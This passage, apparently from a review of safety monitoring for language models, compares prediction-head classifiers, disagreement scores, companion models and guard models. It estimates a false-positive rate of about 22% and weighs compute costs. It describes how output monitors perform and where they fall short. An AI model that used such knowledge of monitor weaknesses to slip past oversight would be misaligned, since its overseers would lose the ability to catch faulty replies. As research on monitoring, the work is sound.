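All of these accuracy figures come from test sets in which half the prompts were unsafe. If the best classifier's errors were evenly divided between safe and unsafe prompts, its false-positive rate would be about 22%, or 220,000 false alarms in a million safe prompts. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more unsafe prompts. Like a disagreement score, the classifier would need calibration at a low false-positive rate before use on live traffic.

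None of the work cited here runs a disagreement score and a prediction-head classifier on the same replies, so their accuracy can't be compared directly. The classifier needs far less compute than a companion that reads every reply, and a guard model becomes practical if it reads only the flagged 1%. An operator would therefore have little reason to run a separate companion for a fault with thousands of labelled examples. The case for a companion is strongest for faults without labelled examples, though the evidence there is modest. The tests by Feng and colleagues showed only a small gain from perplexity.
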